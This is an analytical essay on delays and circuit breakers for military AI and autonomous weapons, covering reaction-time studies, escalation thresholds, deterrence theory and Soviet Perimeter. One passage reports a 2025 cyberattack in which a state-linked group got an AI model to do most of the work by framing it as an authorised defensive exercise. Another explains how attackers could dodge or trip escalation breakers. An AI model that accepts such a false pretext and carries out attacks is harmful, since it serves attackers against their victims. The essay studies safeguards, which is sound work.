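| Remember where the cars were | Improvement up to about 12 seconds |
| Judge the cars' relative speeds | Still improving at 20 seconds |
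| Regain fully steady control of the car | Up to 20 or 40 seconds |

People also differ widely in how quickly they resume control. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers who were not in an emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Claims Journal (2017).

The hazard experiment is the most direct support for a five-second delay. Drivers in it stopped getting better at counting cars after seven seconds, but they were still getting better at judging speed after 20. The speed result is more relevant to an officer who has to decide whether a boat is attacking or just passing, because the officer needs to know its speed and course. However, a military console can display speed as a number, which might make the officer's task quicker than the driver's.

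Other differences suggest that an officer would need longer. The drivers watched each clip from the start and made no decisions about it, so the experiment mostly tested perception, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. An officer may be looking at something else when the recommendation appears. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) later estimated that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness.

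The three-second limit has the least evidence behind it. In a pilot study, seven people watched traffic and pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and three was the minimum. The main experiment looked for the point at which extra time stops helping, not for the minimum people need. People can also learn something useful in much less than three seconds. In one study that Lu and colleagues cite, radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second detected 70 percent of obvious cancers and 30 percent of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 and 74 percent. Extra time helped most with the subtle cancers, and a target that software has misidentified may well be a similarly subtle case.

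The ten-second ceiling rests on a misreading. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had 24 people play infantry soldiers in a simulation and try to shoot only enemies. A handheld device showed them where friendly soldiers were. When its information was ten seconds old, they shot more of their own side, even when they knew about the lag, but did not hit significantly fewer enemies. Because the ten seconds were the age of the information and not time spent thinking, the experiment gives no reason to keep a delay under ten seconds. It does give a reason to keep updating the display during the delay. If the display froze when the machine made its recommendation, its information would be five seconds old by the time the officer could fire.

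Americans for Responsible Innovation also gives evidence that counts against its own proposed five-second minimum. It says that the operators in the Patriot shootings of 2003 had ten seconds or less, too little time to understand a recommendation and override it. Other accounts say the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. With a minute, or even nearly ten seconds, the crew had more than the proposed minimum and still fired. Viteznik concedes that a five-second minimum would not fix this problem by itself, though she thinks it could make a fix possible.

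Five seconds is thus a reasonable guess at how much delay armed forces might accept. The research on driving suggests that five seconds is long enough for people to react to an obvious danger, but often too short for them to discover a hidden mistake.

### Halting when the fighting grows too fast

A fixed delay applies equally to a routine strike and to the first shot of a war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an American battalion commander, a mathematician and a former bond trader, proposes a delay that begins only when a conflict is escalating. Treaties would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker. If fighting escalated too quickly, it would make autonomous weapons and decision-support systems pause or scale back their attacks. Surveillance would continue, so commanders would not lose sight of events as market makers lost sight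 of prices in August 2015.

The authors, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, suggest measuring escalation by the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. They give no formula, but a simple one could be

E = N + 5A + 5W

where N is the number of weapon systems that have started firing in the last ten minutes, A is the number of places where fighting has started in that time, and W is the number of new kinds of weapon in use. Suppose the breaker trips when E passes 20. If six weapon systems of two kinds start firing in one place, E is 6 + 5 + 10 = 21, and the breaker trips.

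An attacker could evade this measure by escalating slowly. In a battle already under way, one side could add 20 more weapons of the same kind every ten minutes, or 120 an hour, without E ever passing 20. Price bands have the same weakness. The measure also counts weapons and ignores the damage they do, so a single torpedo that sinks an aircraft carrier scores only 11.

An attacker could also trip the breaker on purpose. After seizing an island, it could open fire with a few cheap drones somewhere else to halt the defender's counter-attack. A commander who expected a halt would have a reason to fire first, much as traders may sell before a market closes. Since the breaker would stop only AI systems, the side with more crewed weapons would lose less from a halt.

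The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper acknowledges some of these problems. Its three authors want a measure that also captures subtler aggression, and rules that let a defender respond in proportion. They accept that defenders might still suffer some short-term defeats, but consider this better than a wider war. But an exception for defenders requires software that can identify the defender. In a flash war, each side's systems would have classified the other side as the attacker.

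The two sides could also calculate different scores. A stock index has one published value, whereas each army would count weapons with its own sensors. If one side detected six systems firing and the other only five, one would stop while the other continued. Brown and his co-authors suggest that the Pentagon's AI office simulate escalation and test breakers in advance. This could at least show how often one side would stop without the other.

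### Holding back only what nobody can undo

In a 2026 working paper, Burak Oktenli, who researches the control of autonomous systems, uses "strategic latency" to mean delay that protects human judgement at chosen points. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he proposes that a weapon hold for a set time before any strike that risks irreversible harm, such as one near protected civilian infrastructure, and abort if nobody authorises the strike within that time. The weapon could still collect sensor data or change position on its own. He rejects slowing every machine to human speed because an enemy who did not do the same would gain an advantage.

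A weapon that aborts by default does not fire when its operator is confused, absent or cut off by jamming. The second Patriot shooting of 2003 shows the danger of firing by default. After the Tornado's loss, the US Army added a delay by keeping launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until someone deliberately readied them. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an officer then ordered launchers to the ready position, intending only to prepare, which was enough for the system to fire automatically.

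Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the AI, ideally anchored in separate hardware, to enforce the hold. His example is a cyberattack on about 30 organisations, disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group got an AI model to do most of the work by presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise. If an enemy can get past a model's restraint with a false story, the hold cannot depend on the model alone.

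The hardest part is deciding which actions should be delayed. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, Dennis Phua suggests four questions to ask before acting on an AI warning: whether others can see the response, whether it could be reversed in light of later information, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows future options. He does not think every response should wait, because in some crises a delay would be too dangerous.

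Phua's test covers acts that Oktenli would leave to machines. Moving a drone, for example, is easy to reverse, but the other side can see it move and may prepare for an attack. Phua notes that extra surveillance can look like a search for targets. In the fictional war by Price and colleagues, the Chinese software's automatic preparations alone alarmed the Americans. Oktenli himself warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. A hold before the final strike would begin only after the earlier steps had alarmed both sides.

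### A person at every shot, and slower institutions

Velez-Green's "human circuit breaker" is a person who must approve each target, so it does not require a fixed delay. In a 2016 passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes, Scharre defended this arrangement, arguing that for many weapons it would add little time because the person would only have to authorise the target, not steer the weapon.

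A feedback loop cannot run faster than its slowest step, so if one country's weapons wait for a person, the exchange slows down even if the other country's weapons fire automatically. The person can also refuse to fire, which could end the exchange. But this safeguard depends on communications, and an enemy will try to jam them. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that lost communications are the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also leave nobody able to call the weapon back.

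Other writers want to slow down institutions rather than weapons. *Governing Acceleration*, an Oxford Political Review article by Oxford undergraduate Anisha Mohammed, proposes compulsory human review at points of escalation, fixed delays for especially risky decisions, and independent teams to challenge the software's recommendations. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, suggests enforced review cycles. These measures are too slow for an exchange of fire, but they suit decisions like the planned boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026, where someone assigned to challenge the report might have caught the chatbot's error sooner.

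*The Politics of Speed*, by Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University, proposes a different kind of delay: a limit on how quickly a model can update its understanding without human oversight. Marwala worries that software may predict an attack and take up a defensive posture, then treat the enemy's alarmed reaction as proof that it was right. Slower updating would give people a chance to notice that their own side had caused the reaction. He also notes that three seconds can be critical against hypersonic missiles or cyberattacks, and he would add checks mainly in diplomacy, strategic planning and nuclear command.

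A smaller change would be to redesign the approval screen. Next to the button to approve an attack, the software could show the main evidence for its recommendation and ask the officer what would prove it wrong. Amoroso and colleagues recommend systems that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and warn them when they are probably relying on the software too much. Such a prompt could help an officer know what to look for, although someone who sees it 50 times a day may learn to click past it.

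### Six drones and a ship

A hypothetical encounter shows how the proposals differ. Six armed drones are circling a rival country's warship at two kilometres, and both sides have set their weapons to fire automatically. One drone swerves to avoid a flock of birds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The drone swerves and heads towards the ship |
| 1 second | The ship's software recommends shooting it down |
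| 2 seconds | The ship's gun fires |
| 4 seconds | The shells destroy the drone |
| 5 seconds | The other five drones each fire a missile at the ship |
| 12 seconds | The gun stops four missiles, and the fifth kills several sailors |
| 15 seconds | The ship's software recommends destroying the drones' control station on land |
| 20 seconds | The ship launches missiles at the station |

If the ship had held its fire, the drone would have turned away at nine seconds. At 40 metres a second, the drone would have needed 50 seconds to reach the ship.

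Under the five-second minimum delay, the ship can fire at six seconds, three seconds before the drone would turn. A cautious officer could wait longer, but the rule doesn't require it. If both countries follow the rule and everyone approves each attack as soon as possible, the ship launches its missiles at the station after 29 seconds instead of 20. The same events happen in the same order, as in any loop where delay changes how long each round takes but not the growth from one round to the next.

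The rule might not even apply to the first shot. If the ship's software mistakes the swerving drone for an incoming munition, the exemption for intercepting projectiles would allow the ship to fire without the delay.

With the circuit breaker, the ship's first shot brings E to 11. The drones' missiles raise it to 21, which trips the breaker at five seconds. The missiles are already in the air by then, so the breaker saves none of the sailors, but it does block the attack on land. If only four drones had fired, E would have stayed at 20, and the breaker would have tripped only after the ship had launched at the control station.

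Oktenli does not say how long his hold should be, so suppose it is ten seconds. The ship's gun must wait until the 11-second mark for authorisation. The drone turns away at nine seconds, and an officer who is watching refuses permission. If the officer does nothing, the gun aborts anyway. But this works only if the designers counted shooting down an uncrewed drone as a high-stakes act, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards apparently did not in 2019. If the designers made the same judgement, the ship would fire at two seconds, and the hold would apply first to the drones' missiles. The drones' operators would have until the 15-second mark to authorise an attack on a crewed ship.

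If a person must approve each target, the outcome depends on that person. An officer who trusts the software may approve the shot in a second, but would see the drone turn after watching it for eight. Another review would come too late to save the drone and the sailors, but it could stop the attack on land, where waiting would add little risk to the ship if the drones had no missiles left. A prompt on the screen could help earlier if it led the officer to watch for a change of course.

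| Rule | Shot at the drone | Missiles at the ship | Attack on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second floor | Four seconds later | Nine seconds later | Nine seconds later |
| Circuit breaker | Too late | Too late | Blocks it |
| Ten-second hold, then abort | Blocks it if it counts as high-stakes, unless someone authorises it | Blocks them unless someone authorises them | Blocks it unless someone authorises it |
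| Approval for each target | Up to the ship's officer | Up to the drones' operators | Up to the ship's officer |
| Second review | Too late | Too late | Can block it |

The table assumes that both countries follow the same rule and that people approve attacks as soon as the five-second floor allows. The example also favours delay because the drone was harmless and far away. An attacking drone flying at the same speed from 300 metres away would have hit the ship before the ten-second hold ended.

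### What people need during a pause

The argument for delay is weakest where it assumes that people judge better with more time. In the encounter, the ten-second hold helped because the drone turned away, the display showed the turn, and the officer had the authority to refuse. If any of these conditions had been missing, the hold would probably not have changed the officer's decision or the outcome.

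Reports from the war in Gaza suggest that time alone can achieve very little. Amoroso and colleagues cite anonymous Israeli sources who told journalists that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person the targeting software had marked, checking that the target was male. The software was reportedly wrong in about 10 percent of cases, sometimes marking people with little or no connection to an armed group. If these allegations are accurate, the reviewers took four times as long as Viteznik's minimum but still could not have caught most of the errors, and spending another 20 seconds on the same check would not have helped.

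A pause is useful only if it gives the person new information, even if the machine already had it. The longer the drivers in the Dutch experiment watched the traffic, the better they remembered it. A few more seconds could likewise help an officer notice something already on the screen, such as the altitude of the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. An officer who knows where the software tends to fail is more likely to notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a record of each system's known weaknesses before the military buys it.

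Supporters of AI in nuclear early warning expect it to identify launches faster and so give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that people would need some or all of that extra time to check that the software was right, particularly if it could not explain its conclusion. If the software saved three minutes and checking took four, leaders would have a minute less than before. But checking can be much quicker when independent evidence is ready, as the sensor data were in November 1979.

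People also need to be able to refuse without ruining their careers. Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone who overrides the software and is wrong will take the blame personally, while someone who follows bad advice can blame the machine. One of the Israeli sources said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. An officer in that position has little reason to use a delay to do anything except approve the attack.

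A pause slows an exchange even if nobody uses it well, which may give leaders elsewhere time to telephone each other. In the drone encounter, the five-second minimum pause gave them nine seconds, too short for a call, but over dozens of rounds the extra time could add up to minutes.

Armed forces could find out how much delay helps by testing their own officers. In an exercise, they could mix false recommendations with correct ones, give officers 5, 10 or 20 seconds to respond, and count how many of each kind the officers rejected. If officers given 20 seconds rejected no more false recommendations than those given 5, the military would do better to change the display, the training or the penalties for refusing than to lengthen the delay.

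## How delay could cause or worsen a crisis

A country that waits before using force may lose weapons or people that a faster response would have saved. Leaders on both sides know this before any fighting starts, so built-in delay can change how they behave in a crisis, sometimes in ways that make war more likely.

### When waiting looks worse than attacking

The economist Thomas Schelling helped create the theory of nuclear deterrence. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could fight only because each fears that the other will strike first. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) illustrates the problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

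Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how great the fear has to be. Let W be the value a government places on peace, S the value of a war in which it strikes first, and R the value of a war in which its enemy does. If the government believes the chance of an attack is p, then waiting is worth

(1 − p) × W + p × R

Striking first is worth S. It looks better than waiting when

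p > (W − S) / (W − R)

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". Suppose peace is worth 0, striking first −20 and being struck first −60. The threshold is 20/60, or 33 percent. Now suppose a compulsory delay would make the country lose more of its forces before it could respond, lowering the value of being struck first to −100. The threshold falls to 20/100, or 20 percent. A government that saw a 25 percent chance of attack would have waited without the delay, but now has a reason to strike, even though its enemy is no more hostile.

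The delay also gives the enemy more reason to strike first, because a slow country is easier to hit. If the enemy started with the same payoffs and its S improves from −20 to −10, its threshold falls from 33 to 17 percent. Ellsberg described a similar double effect from a plan to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites where they would be slow to launch. The missiles could do great damage in an American first strike, but the Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack. They would therefore have made both governments quicker to attack, although the Americans meant them as a deterrent.

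Delay can also make an attack less likely by giving each side time to discover that an alarm is false. Schelling pointed out that for a given budget, a warning system that misses fewer real attacks will usually raise more false alarms, such as by mistaking a seagull for an aircraft. When a government becomes more afraid, it tends to accept weaker evidence of an attack. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to accept weaker evidence too. In Schelling's model, both sides would be safer if both demanded stronger evidence. They would do best with no warning system at all if they were equally likely to attack on purpose, had to use identical systems, and neither valued a successful surprise attack more than peace.

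Delay can reduce the chance of an attack, but it can also increase the damage if one comes. With peace worth 0, the expected loss from waiting is the chance of attack multiplied by the damage. If delay raises the damage from 60 to 100, it must cut the chance of attack by at least two fifths, or waiting becomes less attractive than it was. Suppose the chance was 24 percent before the delay, for an expected loss of 14.4. If delay on both sides cuts the chance to 10 percent, the expected loss falls to 10 and the crisis is calmer. If it cuts the chance only to 21 percent, the expected loss rises to 21, and striking first, at a loss of 20, becomes the better choice.

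These payoffs are invented, and no government could measure its own with much confidence. Ellsberg claimed only that such a framework was "a machine for asking useful questions". The framework also leaves out how fear grows. When Schelling modelled two rational players who each knew the true chance that the other would attack by mistake, either that chance was high enough to justify attacking immediately or both held back. Fear spiralled only when he added nervous people, or warning systems that each side kept adjusting. Automated weapons have adjustable thresholds of this kind, so the model with the spiral probably fits them better.

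### Commanders who plan around the delay

A commander who knows permission will take ten minutes can ask for it ten minutes earlier, when the evidence is weaker. The commander can also keep forces at a higher level of alert, or ask for pre-delegated authority so that the delay never applies. Traders make a similar adjustment when they sell before an expected halt.

Fear of being too slow can have this effect even without a compulsory delay. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that governments may fear losing a fast conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on warning or give authority to subordinates in advance. Erskine and Miller note that, in some settings, automated self-defence could amount to letting a machine start a war. If officers think a delay is unworkable, it could push them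 towards such arrangements, which its designers most wanted to avoid.

The standard historical example is the start of the First World War. The European powers had planned to call up their reserves and send them to the frontiers by rail. Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966; reprinted in part in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it*, 2026) that a country took the same steps to prepare for war as to start one, so its neighbours could not tell which it was doing. Stopping the trains once they were moving would have thrown the army into confusion. Russia could have called up only the troops facing Austria-Hungary, which would not have threatened Germany, but it could not then have switched to full mobilisation and would have been exposed if Germany attacked.

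Germany had its own reason to hurry. Gavin explains in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian preparation damaged the plan. German leaders also expected Russia's railways to improve, which would have made a later war harder to win.

Mobilisation imposed a delay of several days between the order and the first large battles. This delay encouraged haste because the side that began mobilising first would finish first. A modern rule could have the same fault if the waiting period began when a commander asked to attack. Commanders on both sides would then have a reason to ask early and often, so that the wait would already be over if they decided to attack.

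The historian Gavin reports that his colleagues now dispute the idea that in 1914 rigid timetables dragged Europe into a war nobody wanted. Austria-Hungary spent more than three weeks deciding how to respond to the assassination of its heir, and still sent Serbia an ultimatum that no sovereign state could easily have accepted. The powers had also come through several dangerous crises between 1905 and 1913 without a general war, although they already had railways and mobilisation plans. The timetables did not create the quarrel, though they probably left diplomats less time in the last days of the crisis.

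Many leaders were also wrong about who would benefit from speed. Van Evera (1984) describes a "cult of the offensive" that spread across Europe even as machine guns, barbed wire and railways were giving defenders a growing advantage. The payoffs in Ellsberg's formula are the ones leaders expect, even if those expectations are wrong. A delay that does little harm in practice could therefore provoke an early attack if commanders believed the delay would ruin them.

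#### Taking missiles off alert

The same argument appears in the long dispute over de-alerting, which means making nuclear missiles slower to launch, for example by storing the warheads separately. The United States and Russia keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes. Supporters of de-alerting say that if launching took hours or days, no government could start a nuclear war over a six-minute false alarm. Opponents fear that in a crisis each side would race to make its missiles ready again, and that the side that finished first might be tempted to attack before the other caught up. The Obama administration gave this reason in 2010 when it decided against lowering the alert rates of American missiles.

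Suppose one country needs two hours to ready its missiles and another needs six. If both start at once, the first will have a usable force four hours before the second does. The second might therefore start readying its missiles at the slightest hint of trouble, which would alarm the first. Schelling described a longer version of this race, between countries that had given up nuclear weapons altogether. If war seemed likely, whichever country could rebuild a small arsenal first would expect to dominate the other.

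It can be just as dangerous if a country cannot stay ready for long. Schelling gave the example of missiles that used refrigerated liquid fuel. Once crews had fuelled them, the fuel might begin to evaporate or the missiles might break down, so they could soon be less ready than if they had never been fuelled. Leaders would then have to choose between using the missiles soon and becoming more vulnerable. Bombers sent into the air on a warning raised the same problem, because they would come home with tired crews and empty tanks. Israel faces it too, because its army is made up largely of reservists and the country cannot keep most of its workers in uniform for long.

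The usual reply is to leave a small, well-hidden force on alert. If the slower country in the example has submarines at sea that can still retaliate, the faster one gains little from a four-hour lead. The race is also avoidable. According to passages that Isegoria reprints, the Soviet Union apparently avoided drastic alert measures during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, possibly so as not to make it worse.

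Some measures avoid the race only because they hardly delay anything. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other, but *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites reports that either country could restore the old targets in ten seconds. De-alerting thus involves a compromise between a delay of seconds, which gives nobody time to investigate an alarm, and a delay of days, which leaves a long period in which one side may be ready and the other not.

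Delay might also make leaders bolder. Schelling suggested that a canoe can be safer than a rowing boat if its passengers sit still for fear of tipping it over. By the same reasoning, governments that rely on a delay to catch their mistakes might send more patrols close to a rival's coast. Schelling said only that a case could be made for this view. Even if the view is right, it seems a poor reason to keep dangerous weapons easy to set off.

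### Restraint that arrives late

When two booksellers' programs drove up a price, delay only slowed the rise. But a delay that holds up the correction instead of the escalation can make a process grow when it would otherwise have settled down.

In a hypothetical case, a country wants 100 drones on patrol near a border but has 120 there after a scare. To recall the extra drones, its software changes the patrol each minute by 20 percent of the gap between 100 and the number in the latest report. If the reports are up to date, the patrol shrinks smoothly to 100. If they are old, the software keeps recalling drones after enough have left, then sends out too many once the reports show a shortage.

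| Minutes after the recall begins | Up-to-date reports | Reports 5 minutes old | Reports 10 minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 | 103 | 90 | 80 |
| 20 | 100 | 104 | 80 |
| 30 | 100 | 99 | 133 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 48 |

When reports are ten minutes old, each swing in the patrol's size is larger than the last. A rival watching the border sees the patrol shrink and then, within minutes, grow well beyond its original size, which could easily look like preparation for an attack. The country running the patrol is also exposed when the patrol is at its smallest.

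If x is the gap between the actual and the desired number of drones, k is the strength of the correction and d is the delay, the rule is

rate of change of x at time t = −k × x(t − d)

The swings die away if k × d is less than π/2, or about 1.57, and grow if it is more. Here k is 0.2 per minute, so k × d is 1 with a delay of five minutes and 2 with a delay of ten.

Schelling's model of two warning systems has a similar condition. Each side adjusts its system to the danger it sees in the other, and the adjustments settle down only if the loop gain is below 1. But his two players see each other's settings immediately. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who wrote an early mathematical theory of arms races, also assumed that each country responds to the other's current stock of weapons. In his equations, the cost of weapons holds each country back. If that restraint took effect years late,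 because budgets and factories are slow to change, a country could overshoot in both directions, like the drone patrol.

Gentler corrections can prevent the swings. With reports ten minutes old, the patrol would settle if the software corrected less than about 16 percent of the reported gap each minute. A competent officer would also remember how many drones had already turned back, which the software does not track. Late correction is therefore most dangerous when a mechanical rule makes large corrections, or when the people giving the orders are not the ones watching the results.

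In June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne headquarters took off although NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack. A ten-minute hold on take-off might have prevented this, but a ten-minute hold on NORAD's message would have made such mistakes more common. This suggests that armed forces should delay the use of force but not communication. Sensor data, messages between governments and orders to stand down all help correct mistakes, so they should travel as fast as possible.

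Some proposals for delay do not make this distinction. Tshilidzi Marwala's limit on how quickly a military model may update its assessment would, as he intends, make it slower to report an attack that isn't happening. It would also make it slower to detect that a real attack had stopped, or that the first report was wrong. A safer version would let the software lower its threat estimate immediately and require human review only before raising it. An enemy could try to exploit this by feeding the software reassuring data, so armed forces would still need to check where such data came from.

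### When only one side slows down

A country that builds in delay when its opponents do not may lose forces it could have defended. For example, a ship might detect eight missiles 40 seconds away and have a gun that can shoot down one every five seconds. If the gun starts at once and never misses, it stops all eight. If it waits ten seconds, it has time for only six shots, and two missiles hit the ship. The USS Stark, which fired nothing in its own defence, shows how much harm can follow a late response.

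The proposals for delay mostly avoid this problem by exempting weapons that intercept projectiles or by letting commanders waive the rule. The harder cases are attacks that can be stopped only by destroying the aircraft, launcher or ship they come from. If only the defender has to wait, the attacker may be able to fire again in the meantime.

Delay can also weaken deterrence. An enemy might think it could seize an island or destroy an airfield before the slower side was allowed to respond. Schelling saw the same dilemma in nuclear forces that had to launch within 15 minutes to survive. A country that acted on every warning might start a war by mistake, but if it was known to doubt its warnings, an enemy might hope to destroy its forces on the ground.

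Schelling's solution was to build forces that could survive an attack, in hardened silos, on mobile launchers or in submarines. A country with such forces can wait, and its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can wait too. Ellsberg reached the same conclusion from his formula. If striking first would leave a government no better off than being struck first, the threshold is 100 percent, and the government would rather wait even if it were certain of an attack. But submarines are expensive, and a country that spends money on hiding its weapons has less to spend on warning systems.

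A country can sometimes gain by slowing down even if its rival doesn't, as long as it slows only its ability to attack. Schelling showed this with an example, slightly simplified here. Two countries each value peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being attacked by surprise at −0.5. Country C has a 60 percent chance of attacking by mistake. Country R never does, and has to decide whether to strike first.

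| | R strikes first | R waits |
|---|---|---|
| R can achieve surprise | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1 |
| R cannot achieve surprise | 0 | 0.1 |

If R can surprise C, striking first looks better to R than waiting. But C can work this out, so it attacks deliberately and both countries end up with 0. If R has visibly given up the ability to surprise C, R prefers to wait. C then has no reason to attack deliberately, and R can expect 0.1 instead of 0. Schelling compared the two countries to business partners who do not trust each other and put separate padlocks on their vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

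This result depends on a fairly narrow range of numbers and on C being able to see that R has changed. It also assumes that R gives up its ability to surprise but keeps its ability to defend itself. Still, it counters the common claim that slowing down unilaterally is always a sacrifice.

Uneven delay can also cause trouble among allies. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, imagines two allied teams that receive the same intelligence from the same sensors. One fires as soon as its software recommends it, while the other waits for a person to review the recommendation. As a result, they waste fuel and surveillance and may miss the best moment to strike. In a crisis the political effect could be worse, because an enemy under fire from the faster team is unlikely to care that the slower team was still reviewing the recommendation.

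Kreps recommends common rules based on the software's confidence level. High-confidence identifications could lead to immediate action, moderate-confidence ones would need human review, and uncertain ones would need more information. Such rules would delay only the doubtful cases, so they would slow responses less than a fixed wait. But software can give a high confidence rating and still be wrong. In 1983 the Soviet warning system falsely reported missile launches to Stanislav Petrov with the highest level of confidence. Kreps is writing about the battlefield, not nuclear warning, but battlefield software could have the same fault.

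### Using automation to gain time

Giving leaders more time does not always require slowing the machines. Horowitz and colleagues argue that some automation could give leaders longer to decide by processing warnings sooner and sending orders more quickly. Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes, confirming the attack takes eight minutes, and sending and carrying out an order takes seven. Leaders have 15 minutes to decide. If automation halves the time needed for both of the other steps, they have 22.5 minutes.

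Amoroso and colleagues pointed out that checking the software could use up the time it saves on warnings. Software that speeds up sending orders doesn't have this problem, because it only passes on a decision that a person has already made. But if someone gives the order by mistake or without authority, others have fewer chances to stop it.

The Soviet Union may have taken this idea to its extreme with a system called Perimeter. Former Soviet officers disagree about how automatic it was and whether it was ever in use. In the version that Horowitz and colleagues describe, leaders would switch it on during a crisis, and it would then work in four steps:

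1. Sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the headquarters of the armed forces.
3. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, which accounts put at between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system gave launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
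4. If those officers decided to act, they launched rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch codes to the missile silos.

Perimeter's purpose was apparently to let Soviet leaders who received an uncertain warning wait to see whether any missiles landed, because the country could retaliate even if they were dead. Without it, they might have felt that they had to launch immediately or lose the chance. In Ellsberg's terms, Perimeter made being struck first look less bad, so it took a greater fear of attack to make striking first look better. The third step also built in a delay, because silence led to a transfer of authority and not directly to a launch.

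The design had serious weaknesses. An accidental nuclear explosion during a communications failure could have looked like the destruction of the government. A few officers in a bunker, cut off from everyone else, would then have had to decide whether to fire much of the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could not deter the United States. Horowitz and colleagues worry that a government may misjudge a crisis because it does not know what risks its rival has accepted.

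In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States develop a system that would use AI to detect an attack and direct a response that leaders had chosen in advance. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, could leave a president too little time to respond.

The comparison with Perimeter is misleading because Perimeter, as Horowitz and colleagues describe it, waited for nuclear explosions and then left the final decision to people. A system fast enough to solve the problem that Lowther and McGiffin describe might have to act on warnings, before anything had exploded. False warnings have been far more common than nuclear attacks, and no one in charge would have time to notice that a warning was false. Perimeter, if it worked as described, gave leaders more time by automating what happened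 after an attack, whereas automating the response to a warning would remove their decision when it matters most.

The United States also has little need for such a system, because its submarines could retaliate after a surprise attack. In 2022 the US government said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues expect the riskiest automation in countries that doubt their ability to retaliate. They report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about responding to a false one. A promise of delay would probably do little to reassure such a government unless the government could also protect its weapons.

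Automation gains useful time only if it uses good information. In the last years of the Cold War, the Soviet intelligence service ran a computer program called VRYAN, which compared American and Soviet strength and was supposed to warn when a pre-emptive strike had become necessary. Officers tended to send it information that fitted their leaders' fears, and its results then strengthened those fears. This loop ran over months and years, so the leaders had enough time, but they needed somebody to challenge the information going into the computer.

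### When delay steadies a crisis

Whether delay helps depends mostly on what a country stands to lose while it waits, and on which action it holds back.

| Condition | Delay tends to steady a crisis when | Delay tends to unsettle it when |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Forces can still respond after an attack | Waiting could cost a country its forces |
| False alarms | Better evidence is likely to arrive during the wait | Nothing new will arrive before the deadline |
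| What waits | Attacks | Defence, warnings and orders to stop |
| Who waits | Both sides, or one side that gives up only its power to surprise | One side that gives up its defence |
| Preparation | Forces can stay ready, or stand down, without becoming weaker | Readiness soon runs out, or the first side to prepare gains a lead |

The survival of a government's forces matters most, because it affects several of the other conditions. A government with secure submarines can ignore a rival's lead in re-alerting and leave its warning system less sensitive, but one whose few missiles sit at known sites may be right to see a compulsory delay as a threat. It should hide or protect the missiles before slowing them down, because otherwise its forces would be both slow and exposed for a time.

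The conditions can also justify delay for one weapon on a ship but not for another. A gun that shoots down missiles should not wait, because the crew could die within seconds and the shot threatens nobody. Missiles aimed at a base on land usually can wait, since the base will still be there in ten minutes. The exception is a base about to launch another attack, so a rule that delays strikes on land targets would need to specify who may decide that an attack is imminent, and on what evidence. In a cyber-attack, software could disconnect a damaged network immediately but delay a counter-attack until someone had identified the attacker.

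Delay also suits cheap, expendable drones, unless commanders come to depend on them to protect something valuable, such as an aircraft carrier or a nuclear base. A delay that was safe before could then give both sides a reason to fire first.

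## Whether rivals could agree on a delay and verify it

A country takes less risk in building a delay into its weapons if its rival does the same, but the two governments would have to agree on a rule. They would have little precedent to follow, because none of the main directives and declarations on military AI sets a minimum time for a decision to use force.

### Time in the existing rules

The Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. It kept the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, pointed out that the department had again not explained what levels are appropriate. The 2023 text still excluded autonomous cyber systems. CNAS (2023) called the phrase about human judgment a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations, so American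 diplomats have been defending a standard that specifies no length of time.

In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). A minimum decision time would be a surprising addition, because in the same memorandum he told agencies to speed up their use of AI.

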